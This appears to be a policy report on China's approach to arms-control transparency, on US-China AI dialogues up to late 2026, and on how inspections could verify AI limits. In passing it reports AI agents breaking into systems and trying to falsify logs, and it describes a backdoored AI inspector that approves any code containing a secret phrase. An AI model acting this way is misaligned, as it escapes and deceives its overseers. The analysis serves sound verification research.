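These inspections are weaker evidence of openness than their number suggests. China says it has no chemical weapons of its own, so the inspectors do not examine anything it relies on for deterrence.

### The numbers it keeps secret

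The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had about 620 nuclear warheads in January 2026, compared with 5,042 for the United States and 5,420 for Russia, according to UA.News' *China calls participation in disarmament talks unfair*. Outsiders have to estimate the Chinese figure. In 2021 researchers studying commercial satellite images found about 300 new missile silos in the Chinese desert that the government had not announced. China also stopped sending the IAEA yearly reports on its civilian plutonium after 2017.

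China has refused three-way nuclear talks with the United States and Russia since 2019, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). In July 2020 Fu Cong, then the foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly join if the United States first cut its arsenal to China's level, which he knew would not happen. Five years later a ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the request to join talks "neither reasonable nor realistic", according to TRT World's *Beijing rejects Trump's call to include China in denuclearisation talks with Russia*. Chinese officials say the countries with the largest arsenals have a "special and primary" responsibility to disarm. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* describes this formula as a way of avoiding serious discussions.

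China held talks on arms control with the United States in November 2023. American officials pressed for more openness about the Chinese arsenal but made little progress, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility*. In July 2024 China suspended the talks in protest at American arms sales to Taiwan. This fits Gavin's claim that political disputes have to be addressed before arms control, though China may also have used the arms sales as an excuse to avoid questions about its arsenal.

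### Why Beijing puts intentions before numbers

Chinese officials want nuclear powers to be open about their intentions before they disclose their arsenals. In the white paper, the government argues that "transparency in intentions and policies is of the most practical significance" and offers its no-first-use pledge as the best example. China made that pledge on the day of its first nuclear test in October 1964.

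China argues that a count of warheads does not show whether their owner would strike first, and that publishing it exposes a small nuclear power more than a large one. In its view, if all five recognized nuclear powers promised never to strike first, they would have less need for big arsenals or for missiles ready to launch within minutes, and could then reduce their warheads. China sent the other four a draft treaty containing this promise in January 1994 and repeated the proposal in July 2024.

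The European Council on Foreign Relations notes that critics call the no-first-use proposal unenforceable because a government can drop such a promise at any moment. The United States also keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first to protect allies such as Japan. But a state that means only to retaliate can show this by storing its warheads away from its missiles, as China long did, and a rival could check this without counting every warhead. That evidence is weakening, since China's government now lists early warning and rapid response among the capabilities it is improving.

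Tong Zhao, a Chinese nuclear expert at the Carnegie Endowment, sees another purpose in the proposal (Clarke, 2025). If the United States agreed to no first use, it would in effect accept that China could always retaliate. Washington has never formally accepted mutual vulnerability with China, and its planned Golden Dome missile defense suggests it does not intend to. The United States and China have therefore not completed the first step from threats to limits, even on nuclear weapons.

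Rust (2025), in *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, treats secrecy as part of a defensive posture and warns that more openness would not necessarily be a good sign. A government may reveal its weapons to frighten someone, and China displayed new nuclear missiles at a military parade in September 2025.

### What changed in 2026

When New START was about to expire in February, Trump turned down a Russian offer to keep its limits for another year and asked for a new agreement that included China, according to Hindustan Times' *'Groundbreaking significance'*. That month an American official accused China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020 and muffling the explosion to hide it. China denied this, and the test-ban treaty's monitoring network had recorded nothing to confirm it.

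In July China fired a missile into the Pacific, its third such test, according to Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026). China warned the United States and other countries beforehand, as it had in 2024. But its only formal agreement to give such warnings is with Russia, and it has rejected calls for new agreements.

Xi, Trump and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and on preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, according to the joint text printed in Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). An analysis in Responsible Statecraft finds this significant because China had not previously agreed to three-way discussions of these risks. But the leaders set no date and announced no arms control talks, and Putin said afterwards that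 nobody would have to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Xi also asked for mechanisms to prevent and manage crises, as City News Service's *China, Russia and US Issue Peace Declaration* reports, but the declaration does not mention them.

The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests following up with a three-way agreement on launch warnings and a 24-hour Chinese crisis center. A more ambitious step would be a voluntary ceiling of 700 deployed missiles and bombers, the old New START limit. China is unlikely to exceed that number anyway, which makes the ceiling easier to accept but less useful, as Gray would have predicted.

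### Culture, weakness, learning and politics

Culture changes slowly, so it cannot easily explain why China rejected the 1963 test ban treaty but accepted the much more intrusive Chemical Weapons Convention 30 years later. Secrecy is not unique to China. Khrushchev rejected Open Skies, and Britain hid its low stocks of war material between the world wars. In *Cultural Realism* (1995), Alastair Iain Johnston found that Ming dynasty strategy mainly favored using force when the dynasty was strong, a preference common among great powers. Distrust of imposed rules is a better explanation, since China usually accepts treaties that it helped to write, although it also joined the NPT, which others had written.

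A simpler explanation for China's secrecy is that a weak nuclear power needs it to survive a first strike. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese scholar, argues in *Certainty of Uncertainty* (2013) that China has deterred attack by leaving its enemies unsure whether they could destroy all its missiles. Suppose a country has 20 missiles, and an attacker knows where they are and has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The attacker's chance of destroying all 20 is about 82 percent (0.99^20). If the attacker thinks there is an even chance that the country has other missiles it has not found, its estimated chance of complete success falls to about 41 percent, even if no other missiles exist.

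This explains why China accepts chemical inspections but will not say how many warheads it has. If the explanation is right, China should become more open as its arsenal grows, because an attacker would have only about a 5 percent chance of destroying all of 300 missiles, even if their positions were known. *Trump says nuclear arms limits with China, Russia will be very hard*, in The Straits Times, cites an estimate that China had about 410 warheads in 2023, and the Pentagon expects it to have more than 1,000 by 2030. But the white paper still gives no figure. Defenders of this explanation can reply that American missile defenses and precision weapons have also improved, so Chinese leaders may not yet feel safe. That reply will be hard to sustain if China still refuses to give numbers when it has well over 1,000 warheads.

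In *Learning Versus Adaptation* (1996), Johnston considered whether officials who take part in international institutions come to believe in arms control (learning) or only find better ways to pursue the same goals (adaptation). He found more evidence of adaptation, though China was building a community of specialists who might change its thinking. The 1996 test ban is the best evidence that institutions influenced China, because signing required a real military sacrifice and refusing would have isolated the country. But China became less open after 2017, which would be unexpected if participation steadily changed Chinese beliefs.

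Tong Zhao attributes this reversal to domestic politics. In *Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (2024), he argues that Xi and those around him see a growing Western threat to their rule and believe that a larger arsenal will make Washington treat China with more respect. Power has become more concentrated, and experts who might question this belief have less influence. His account fits the timing of the build-up, but it is hard to test because the leadership's deliberations are secret, and it explains less about the decades before Xi.

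Military weakness probably explains most of China's record up to the 2010s, and Zhao's account helps explain the years since. Both explanations suggest that threats against Chinese data centers would make inspection harder to obtain. A weaker state hides more when it fears attack, and leaders who already think the West wants to bring them down would take the threat as proof. American efforts to widen the lead in AI could have a similar effect, so chip controls that strengthen Washington's bargaining position may also make Beijing less willing to open its sites to inspectors.

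### China's terms for AI

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan in Shanghai and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which would probably be based there. The plan covers safety testing, common standards and help for poorer countries, and gives the United Nations a central role, but it does not limit training or provide for inspectors. As in nuclear matters, China prefers universal forums to bilateral talks in which the United States questions it.

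China also connects safety with access to technology. In the white paper, the government says that every country has a right to develop AI for peaceful purposes and opposes "deliberately created sci-tech barriers", a phrase that fits American chip controls. Guo Jiakun said the AI dialogue that China and the United States agreed on in September 2026 rested on respect, fairness and reciprocity, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Beijing is therefore likely to ask for access to chips, or at least for equal inspections, in return for admitting inspectors.

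China has been clearest about human control. Its government wants people to bear final responsibility for military AI and to keep weapons systems under their control. Xi agreed with President Biden in Lima in November 2024 that humans should decide on any use of nuclear weapons. Perry World House suggests that China and the United States may agree more easily on AI in nuclear forces than on other AI or nuclear questions. These commitments do not limit how capable AI may become, and outsiders would struggle to verify what software a nuclear command center uses.

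Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese colonel, proposed five steps before the Shenzhen summit, including a rule on human control. He also wanted the three powers to exchange lists of civilian nuclear sites that none of them would attack. India and Pakistan have exchanged such lists every year since 1992. Two AI powers could do the same for data centers that serve hospitals, banks and ordinary customers. But a state could try to protect a dangerous project by listing it.

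### Chinese views of deterrence and verification

Chinese scholars have published little about MAIM, so most predictions of how Beijing would behave under it come from Western writers such as Delaney. China's official positions fit MAIM poorly. The government opposes attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities, condemns cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and promises to take "all necessary measures" against attacks on its own. It also treats a country's networks as part of its sovereign territory. Openly claiming a right to sabotage American data centers would undercut China's case against American hacking, though its cyber forces might act differently in secret.

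Some leading Chinese scientists have supported limits that resemble MAIM's red line. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, a Turing Award winner, joined Western colleagues in calling for several prohibitions, including one on AI systems that can copy or improve themselves without explicit human approval and help. This would forbid an unsupervised intelligence recursion. In Venice that September, a similar group asked governments and donors to fund research on verification, including ways for states to check each other's claims about AI safety. The scientists do not speak for the Chinese government, but Evangelista's history of the Soviet case shows that such contacts can matter later if a leader wants to use them.

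### Whether the leadership expects superintelligence

At a Politburo meeting on AI in April 2025, Xi said that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities and called for early warning and emergency response. A government-backed safety framework published that September listed people losing control of AI among the dangers. These are signs of concern, but most Chinese policy treats AI as a technology to spread through the economy. The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 sets targets of 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

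Trump claimed after the September 2026 summit that Xi seemed to like the term "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry replied only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint, and kept calling the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The reply could reflect doubt about superintelligence, or just caution about adopting an American slogan.

If Chinese leaders see AI mainly as an economic tool, they have little reason to attack an American project, and the pressure that MAIM depends on would be weak. They would also have little reason to accept burdensome limits to prevent superintelligence. If their view changed suddenly, they might gain both reasons at once, when the two governments had the least time to design inspections. This is an argument for starting technical work while Chinese leaders are still relaxed about AI.

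### Inspections that Beijing might accept

China's record suggests it would be most open to inspection by an international body, under rules that applied equally to American sites and that Chinese officials had helped to write. It would probably want a vote before any surprise inspection and would resist inspections triggered by American intelligence alone. Routine visits to declared commercial data centers would resemble the inspections it accepts at chemical plants, but visits to military computing sites would not. China has never allowed foreign inspectors to count its nuclear warheads.

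Data center inspections would need to be much more frequent than China's chemical inspections. China's 508 industrial inspections took place over nearly 28 years, or about 18 a year. If it declared 50 large data centers, that rate would allow one visit to each every 2.8 years, while a developer can train an advanced model in months. Permanent instruments would better cover the time between visits. China already hosts such instruments at monitoring stations for the test-ban treaty, but the treaty organization certified the first station in December 2016, 20 years after China signed.

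Cooperation between scientists might speed up the technical work on AI verification if both governments protected it. In the 1990s, American and Chinese nuclear weapons laboratories worked together on methods of accounting for nuclear material, which they demonstrated in Beijing in 1998. The exchange collapsed soon afterwards, when a committee of the US Congress accused China of stealing American warhead designs. American fear of espionage could stop joint work on AI verification as easily as Chinese secrecy could.

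This fairly hopeful reading would be weaker if Beijing accepted monitors only at sites that do no advanced work, or if it again suspended technical talks because of Taiwan, which would suggest that inspections could not continue during a crisis. The clearest test would be to offer China equal inspections under an international body, with some easing of chip controls and no threat of sabotage. If China refused, its military weakness and distrust of Washington would no longer be enough to explain its secrecy.

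## US-China understandings on cyber and AI, 2015 to 2026

China has never agreed to limit the size of its nuclear arsenal, but since 2015 it has reached several informal understandings with the United States on cyber theft and AI. For some of them, the only record is what each government said after a meeting. They can still be first steps towards formal limits if both sides keep to them long enough to want a written agreement.

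### How a promise can hold without a treaty

A state will keep an informal promise if it would lose more in later dealings by breaking it than it would gain at once. In the first section's game, each side gets 3 points if both hold back, 2 if both race, and 4 if it races alone. If the two play many rounds, a single breach gains 1 point, but if the rival notices and stops cooperating, the cheater loses 1 point in every later round. If the rival notices every breach, both sides will keep the promise as long as they expect at least one more round. If it notices only one breach in ten, they must expect at least ten more. The promise must also make clear what counts as a breach, or a government may mistake a harmless act for one and retaliate.

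The United States and the Soviet Union turned a loose code of this kind into an agreement in 1972. Their warships had spent the 1960s shadowing and aiming guns at each other, and occasionally colliding, although international rules for avoiding collisions already existed. The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. The two navies signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972, the day before Nixon and Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty.

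The agreement committed both navies to the existing rules for avoiding collisions and added a few new ones. Crews could not simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships, or shine searchlights on those ships' bridges. A ship following another had to keep a safe distance, though the negotiators never agreed on a specific figure. Each navy would warn mariners three to five days before a dangerous exercise, and officers from both would meet every year to review incidents.

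In *A Quiet Success for Arms Control* (1985), Sean Lynn-Jones found that the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement had made serious incidents rarer. It had the conditions an informal promise needs, since sailors could see a breach and the navies met at sea constantly. The annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. But the agreement regulated how captains behaved and never led to a limit on the number of warships.

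The American and Chinese militaries have had a similar forum since 1998 and rules for encounters at sea and in the air since 2014. They reviewed those rules in Shanghai in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). This forum has been less steady than the Soviet one. China cancelled the forum's meetings in August 2022 to protest a visit to Taiwan by Nancy Pelosi, then the US House speaker.

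### The 2015 pledge on commercial theft

In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In August 2015, weeks before Xi Jinping was due in Washington, American newspapers reported that the Obama administration was preparing sanctions on Chinese firms that had profited from stolen secrets. Xi sent a senior security official ahead to negotiate. On 25 September he and Obama announced that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" to give its companies an advantage. They also set up a regular dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline. The G20 governments endorsed the same norm that November.

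The pledge did not cover ordinary espionage, so whether a theft violated it depended on what the government did with the stolen files. A government could take an aircraft design to study a rival's air force but could not pass it to a manufacturer. Both uses begin with the same break-in, and the victim rarely learns where the files went.

In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the security company FireEye tracked 72 groups that it believed were working from China or for Chinese interests. It counted about 60 intrusions in February 2013 but fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline had begun by mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it partly to American indictments and the threat of sanctions, and partly to Xi's reorganization of the armed forces and crackdown on officers who hacked for private profit. The counts would also have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding. CrowdStrike,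 another security company, reported new intrusions at American technology and drug companies beginning the day after the pledge was announced.

In November 2018, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month the Justice Department charged two more Chinese hackers, and Britain and other allies joined in the accusation, which China denied. The United States had by then imposed tariffs on Chinese goods, partly over stolen technology, so Beijing had less to gain from complying with the agreement.

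The threat of sanctions probably helped produce the pledge, which makes this the best example in the US-China record of pressure leading to an understanding. As with the oil sanctions on Iran, Washington threatened a penalty that it could withhold in exchange for a promise, and it had not threatened to damage Chinese computers.

### Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI, and the experts met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), the Americans raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". In its own account, China complained of American restrictions on its AI industry. Neither government announced any agreement, and they held no second round before Biden left office.

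Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* argues that the talks drifted to politics and trade because Washington sent technical experts while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials. The mismatch may have been smaller than that, because the White House also listed China's science, industry and cyberspace agencies among the attendees.

In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. This commitment is much clearer than the one made in 2015, and both governments included it in their written accounts. But neither can see the other's command software, so a breach would probably be discovered only in a crisis. Both governments also gave up little by making the promise, since neither was known to be planning to let a machine order a launch. In May 2026, The Standard's *China, US should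 work together to promote AI development, governance* observed that little further cooperation had followed.

### The summits of 2026

During Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, mainly to keep powerful models out of the hands of non-state actors (Malay Mail, 2026). Anthropic had recently withheld its Mythos model from public release for fear that hackers would exploit it. On 19 May, Guo Jiakun of the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) covers aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI.

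Officials held the first session that September as part of a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The United States proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents that threatened national security. Xi then visited Washington, where he and Trump approved a regular dialogue and a communication channel for incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026)).

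Both governments published short texts. The White House called the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use that term, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) used the term "AI".

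Bessent described the American agenda in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to keep human judgment in command. He also said the dialogue should prevent misunderstandings and that either government should be able to warn the other quickly of a serious incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that China's public summary did not list these subjects.

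The next exchange was due in November. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue that month or any exchange of testing methods. Bessent reported the main result on CNBC the next day, saying the presidents had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement included this. In the Chinese account, Xi said that AI must always remain under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)). Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese account contained no specific limits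 on military systems.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Raised China's misuse of AI | Objected to American restrictions |
| Beijing, May 2026 | AI absent from the White House summary; Bessent spoke of a "protocol" | Agreement on an intergovernmental dialogue |
| Washington, September 2026 | "Super Intelligence" dialogue and incident channel | AI dialogue and incident channel |
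| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans involved in major military actions | AI always under human control |

### How far this is from arms control

The 2026 understandings do not limit compute, training or model capabilities. They provide for no inspections, and neither government has said which incidents it would report. The promise of human control comes closest to arms control, because it would restrict what armed forces do. But Trump said after the meeting that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. Without a definition, human control could mean that a commander approves every strike, or that a commander approves a whole operation and leaves each strike to software. In late November, Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither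 side had explained how the understanding would work.

The incident channel needs a threshold before either side can use it consistently. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. These standards would treat the same event differently. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered closed parts of an Australian government service for health statistics, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patient records. If the service had been Chinese, Triolo's standard would have required a call to Beijing, while Chan's probably would not have. A low threshold gives earlier warning, but each report also gives a rival information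 about weaknesses in the reporting country's models.

Triolo adds that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The United States has taken a small step in this direction. Under a voluntary accord with the White House, six companies agreed to announce by 31 December how they will monitor models to keep them from unexpectedly entering computer systems (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). Even with monitoring, a company may not know that it has an incident to report. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, for example, tried to falsify the logs of what they had done.

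The government receiving a call on the AI channel also has to believe it. After a collision at sea, both crews had seen what happened, but a government that had ordered a cyberattack could use the channel to call it an accident. A government whose attack really was an accident might have to hand over internal records to prove it. The channel could therefore create some demand for verifying past events, though not for verifying limits.

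US and Chinese officials could follow the model of the incidents-at-sea agreement, starting by banning a few acts, such as letting autonomous agents probe hospitals or nuclear command systems, and reviewing possible breaches every year. Melanie Sisson of Brookings told VOA that even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later cooperation. But the naval precedent suggests that a code of conduct can work well for decades without leading to a cap on weapons.

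Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan, and Trump repeated in Shenzhen that he opposes global regulation. Chan calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

### What brought the two sides to talk

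Officials most often cite fear of accidents and hackers as the reason for the talks. Bessent spoke of non-state actors in May and of misunderstandings in November. The newsletter AI Safety in China reported that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University warned just before the Beijing summit that one country might mistake another's malfunctioning AI for a deliberate attack. The dates only partly support this explanation. Biden and Xi agreed to talk in 2023, before any of the recent incidents, so rogue agents did not start the process. But the public accounts from May mention no incident channel, and Washington proposed one in September, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July.

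Trade diplomacy explains the setting better. The treasury secretary led the American side, and the first session took place inside a trade negotiation. A dialogue also gave both presidents something to announce that required little of either. China's further motive is to slow American chip controls. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Xi still received Trump with unusual warmth, which The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* interprets as an attempt to contain the dispute. None of this explains why the two governments chose an incident channel over another gesture that required as little.

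Little public evidence suggests that either side entered the dialogue because it feared sabotage of its AI projects. No official statement on the talks mentions attacks on data centers. Governments might hide such a fear, and people in Washington do hold some of the beliefs behind MAIM. In September Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez (2026), in *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). But at the time he was working on a warning system rather than a threat.

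Deterrence arguably contributed too, though more indirectly. The channel makes sense because each country can already hurt the other, since an accident is dangerous only if the other side might mistake it for an attack and retaliate. This fits the second step of the path from threats to limits, in which rivals try to avoid mistaken attacks. Existing vulnerability can therefore be enough to start talks, without a new threat against AI projects.

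A supporter of MAIM can reply that two and a half years of talks since Geneva have produced no limits, as one should expect when nobody faces a penalty for racing. This argument is somewhat persuasive, and the 2015 pledge is evidence that a penalty can help. But the talks have also stalled, more simply, because the American government thinks it is ahead and opposes limits. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship can support, because China is near enough behind to believe it can catch up.

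Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations thinks Washington should consider loosening chip controls in exchange for an AI safety pact with China, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. Triolo warns in the same article that stronger efforts to hold China back will make technical talks harder.

The next change in the channel may help distinguish these motives. If the two governments define a reportable incident after another rogue agent causes damage, fear of accidents will look like the stronger motive. If they do so only after one catches the other tampering with a training run, the case for deterrence will be stronger than it is now.

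## Building verification for AI limits, and the time it would take

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but not to inspect each other's data centers. If they agreed to inspections, inspectors could probably start counting chips within a year. Showing what those chips compute without exposing the owner's secrets would take longer, and nobody knows how much time the two countries have to work out how to do it.

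### One data center under inspection

Suppose the two governments ban training runs above a certain size, and one of them owns a data center with 50,000 AI chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the checking into four tasks. Inspectors must confirm that the chips did the work the owner reports, that this work obeyed the rules, that the chips did no other large job, and that the state has no large hidden site. A state that cheats will do so wherever the checking is weakest, so even perfect monitoring of the 50,000 chips is of little use if inspectors would miss a second site.

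The owner first declares where the site is, how many chips it holds and what they have been running. To support the last claim, the owner submits model weights, data and code only to secure machines that release nothing except the results of agreed tests.

Inspectors then count the chips. Scher and Thiergart consider this technically feasible today (*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 2024). Each government would keep a registry of chips, and inspectors would check a random sample and install cameras so that nobody could move the rest unseen. The sample can be small. If the owner has secretly removed 5 percent of the chips, a check of 100 has a 99 percent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95^100). If only 1 percent are gone, inspectors need to check about 300 to have a 95 percent chance.

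Chips might also report their locations. A server at a known place would send a chip a signal and time the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometers. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, and a state that extracted the key could have another machine answer from somewhere else. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought chips able to resist a determined state were at least two years away.

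Finding out what the chips computed is harder. In a 30-day month, 50,000 chips provide 36 million chip-hours. The owner declares its jobs, and inspectors rerun a random selection on a small cluster that both sides trust, to see whether they get the same results. Power meters give a separate estimate of how hard the chips worked. Suppose the owner can account for 33 million hours and a forbidden run needs 10 million. The 3 million missing hours are too few for one, but four such months would be enough, so inspectors have to add up the gaps over time.

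Scher and Thiergart also describe a cruder method that requires no access to code. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still run AI systems that answer users' questions, but they could not exchange data efficiently enough for a large training run. This would probably take only minor changes to existing equipment. The method suits a ban on large training runs better than a ban on intelligence recursion, because AI systems running on a single group of chips could still write code and plan experiments.

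### Finding the sites that nobody declared

Satellites reliably find data centers that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The research group Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. It looked only for large sites, so a government could find more. Epoch had more success tracing ownership. It linked 15.7 million chips to particular companies and attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China.

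Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of verification to fail as training becomes more efficient. If training costs fall to a third each year, as assumed earlier, a forbidden run that needs a 100-megawatt site today would need 33 megawatts after one year, 11 after two and less than 4 after three.

Following the chips from the factory is more promising. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all of those chips. If inspectors tracked every new chip into a monitored site, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario for a US-China agreement. According to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), the scenario assumes that the two governments can track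 98.5 percent of chips. That would leave about 300,000 chips in today's stock untracked, six times the number in the example. They would matter much less if they were scattered among hundreds of small owners than if one government had collected them.

### What exists already

Baker and colleagues sort the available methods into six layers. Each layer could in principle verify compliance on its own, so the system could still work if one failed.

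| Layer | What it would do | Present state | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Keep signed records of what each chip ran | Partly in use, but probably hackable by a state | Inspectors must trust the chip's maker |
| Network taps | Copy data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | Mostly a design | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Check that declared work adds up to all the work done | Unsolved technical problems | Needs a cluster that both sides trust |
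| Whistleblower programs | Reward staff for reporting violations | Could start soon | Depends on how many know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Look for inconsistent accounts | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spy on sites and communications | In use | Hard to show the evidence to others |

The most advanced prototype belongs to the first layer and uses Confidential Computing, a chip feature that lets two parties run an agreed program on their combined data without either seeing the other's part. The UK AI Security Institute has used this feature to run confidential safety tests in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined, a privacy technology nonprofit. But the developer in the pilot was friendly and had no reason to attack the equipment, unlike a government hiding a forbidden project.

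For the second layer, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes collecting evidence at the link between a data center and the outside world, so that inspectors would not have to trust a processor inside the data center. They would still need to work out whether the traffic matched a permitted job.

Several verification methods together can be much stronger than one. If three independent methods each have a 50 percent chance of catching a secret training run, there is an 87.5 percent chance that at least one will catch it. But the methods may fail together. A state that can intimidate its engineers weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and adding equipment at a declared site does not help find a hidden one.

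### People in place of machines

Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors' access can often replace missing verification technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes this idea furthest by proposing "Whole-Lab Inspection". American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read messages and work logs. On this view, governments could slow AI down without waiting years for better devices.

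*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) suggests that inspectors also review code, check whether developers carry out promised safety measures, and interview important staff. A developer could evade inspection by finishing its work at an organization that had not registered as an AI developer, but inspectors who read the developer's messages might notice staff and money going there.

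*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates in-person inspection as "currently deployable", but notes that it is labor-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. Its larger drawback is that an inspector who reads work logs every day learns how the company builds its models, which is the transparency-security trade-off at its worst. The leading country would reveal more than the other, and might agree only if it had already decided to stop advancing. Whole-Lab Inspection therefore suits a halt better than a speed limit, because a company that has stopped has less to lose from sharing its methods, though its existing weights would still need protection.

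### An inspector that reports one word

AI-assisted inspection is meant to be as thorough as a human reader without leaking secrets. Both governments would first agree on an AI model and the rules it should apply. The data center's owner would load its code and records into a sealed computer on site. The AI would study them and report only "compliant" or "not compliant". The computer would then erase what the AI had read.

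Limiting each verdict to one bit of information protects the model's owner. Weekly inspections would release 52 bits a year, while a model with a trillion weights, stored at 16 bits each, contains 16 trillion bits. Even a dishonest inspector could not smuggle the model out in its verdicts, provided that the computer had no other way to communicate.

But each side has to trust the AI. Whoever trained it could have taught it to approve any code that contained a secret phrase, or to report a false violation when a government wanted a pretext for sabotage. Letting both governments study the AI beforehand would help them find such tricks, but the owner could also practice writing code that fooled it. Baker and colleagues describe the same problem with secret tests, which are harder to cheat but require the owner to accept something it cannot fully examine. The inspection also still depends on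 chip records or reruns to confirm that the code the AI read is the code the chips ran.

One answer is to use two AI inspectors, one from each country, and require both to approve. That protects against a hidden instruction to approve, but it produces more false alarms. If each inspector wrongly rejects an honest site 2 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one will do so in about 4 percent of inspections. With weekly inspections, an honest data center would fail about twice a year. Under MAIM a false alarm might lead to an attack, so a failed inspection would have to be treated as only the start of an inquiry. Baker and colleagues suggest asking for clarification, then demanding a closer inspection or a temporary pause.

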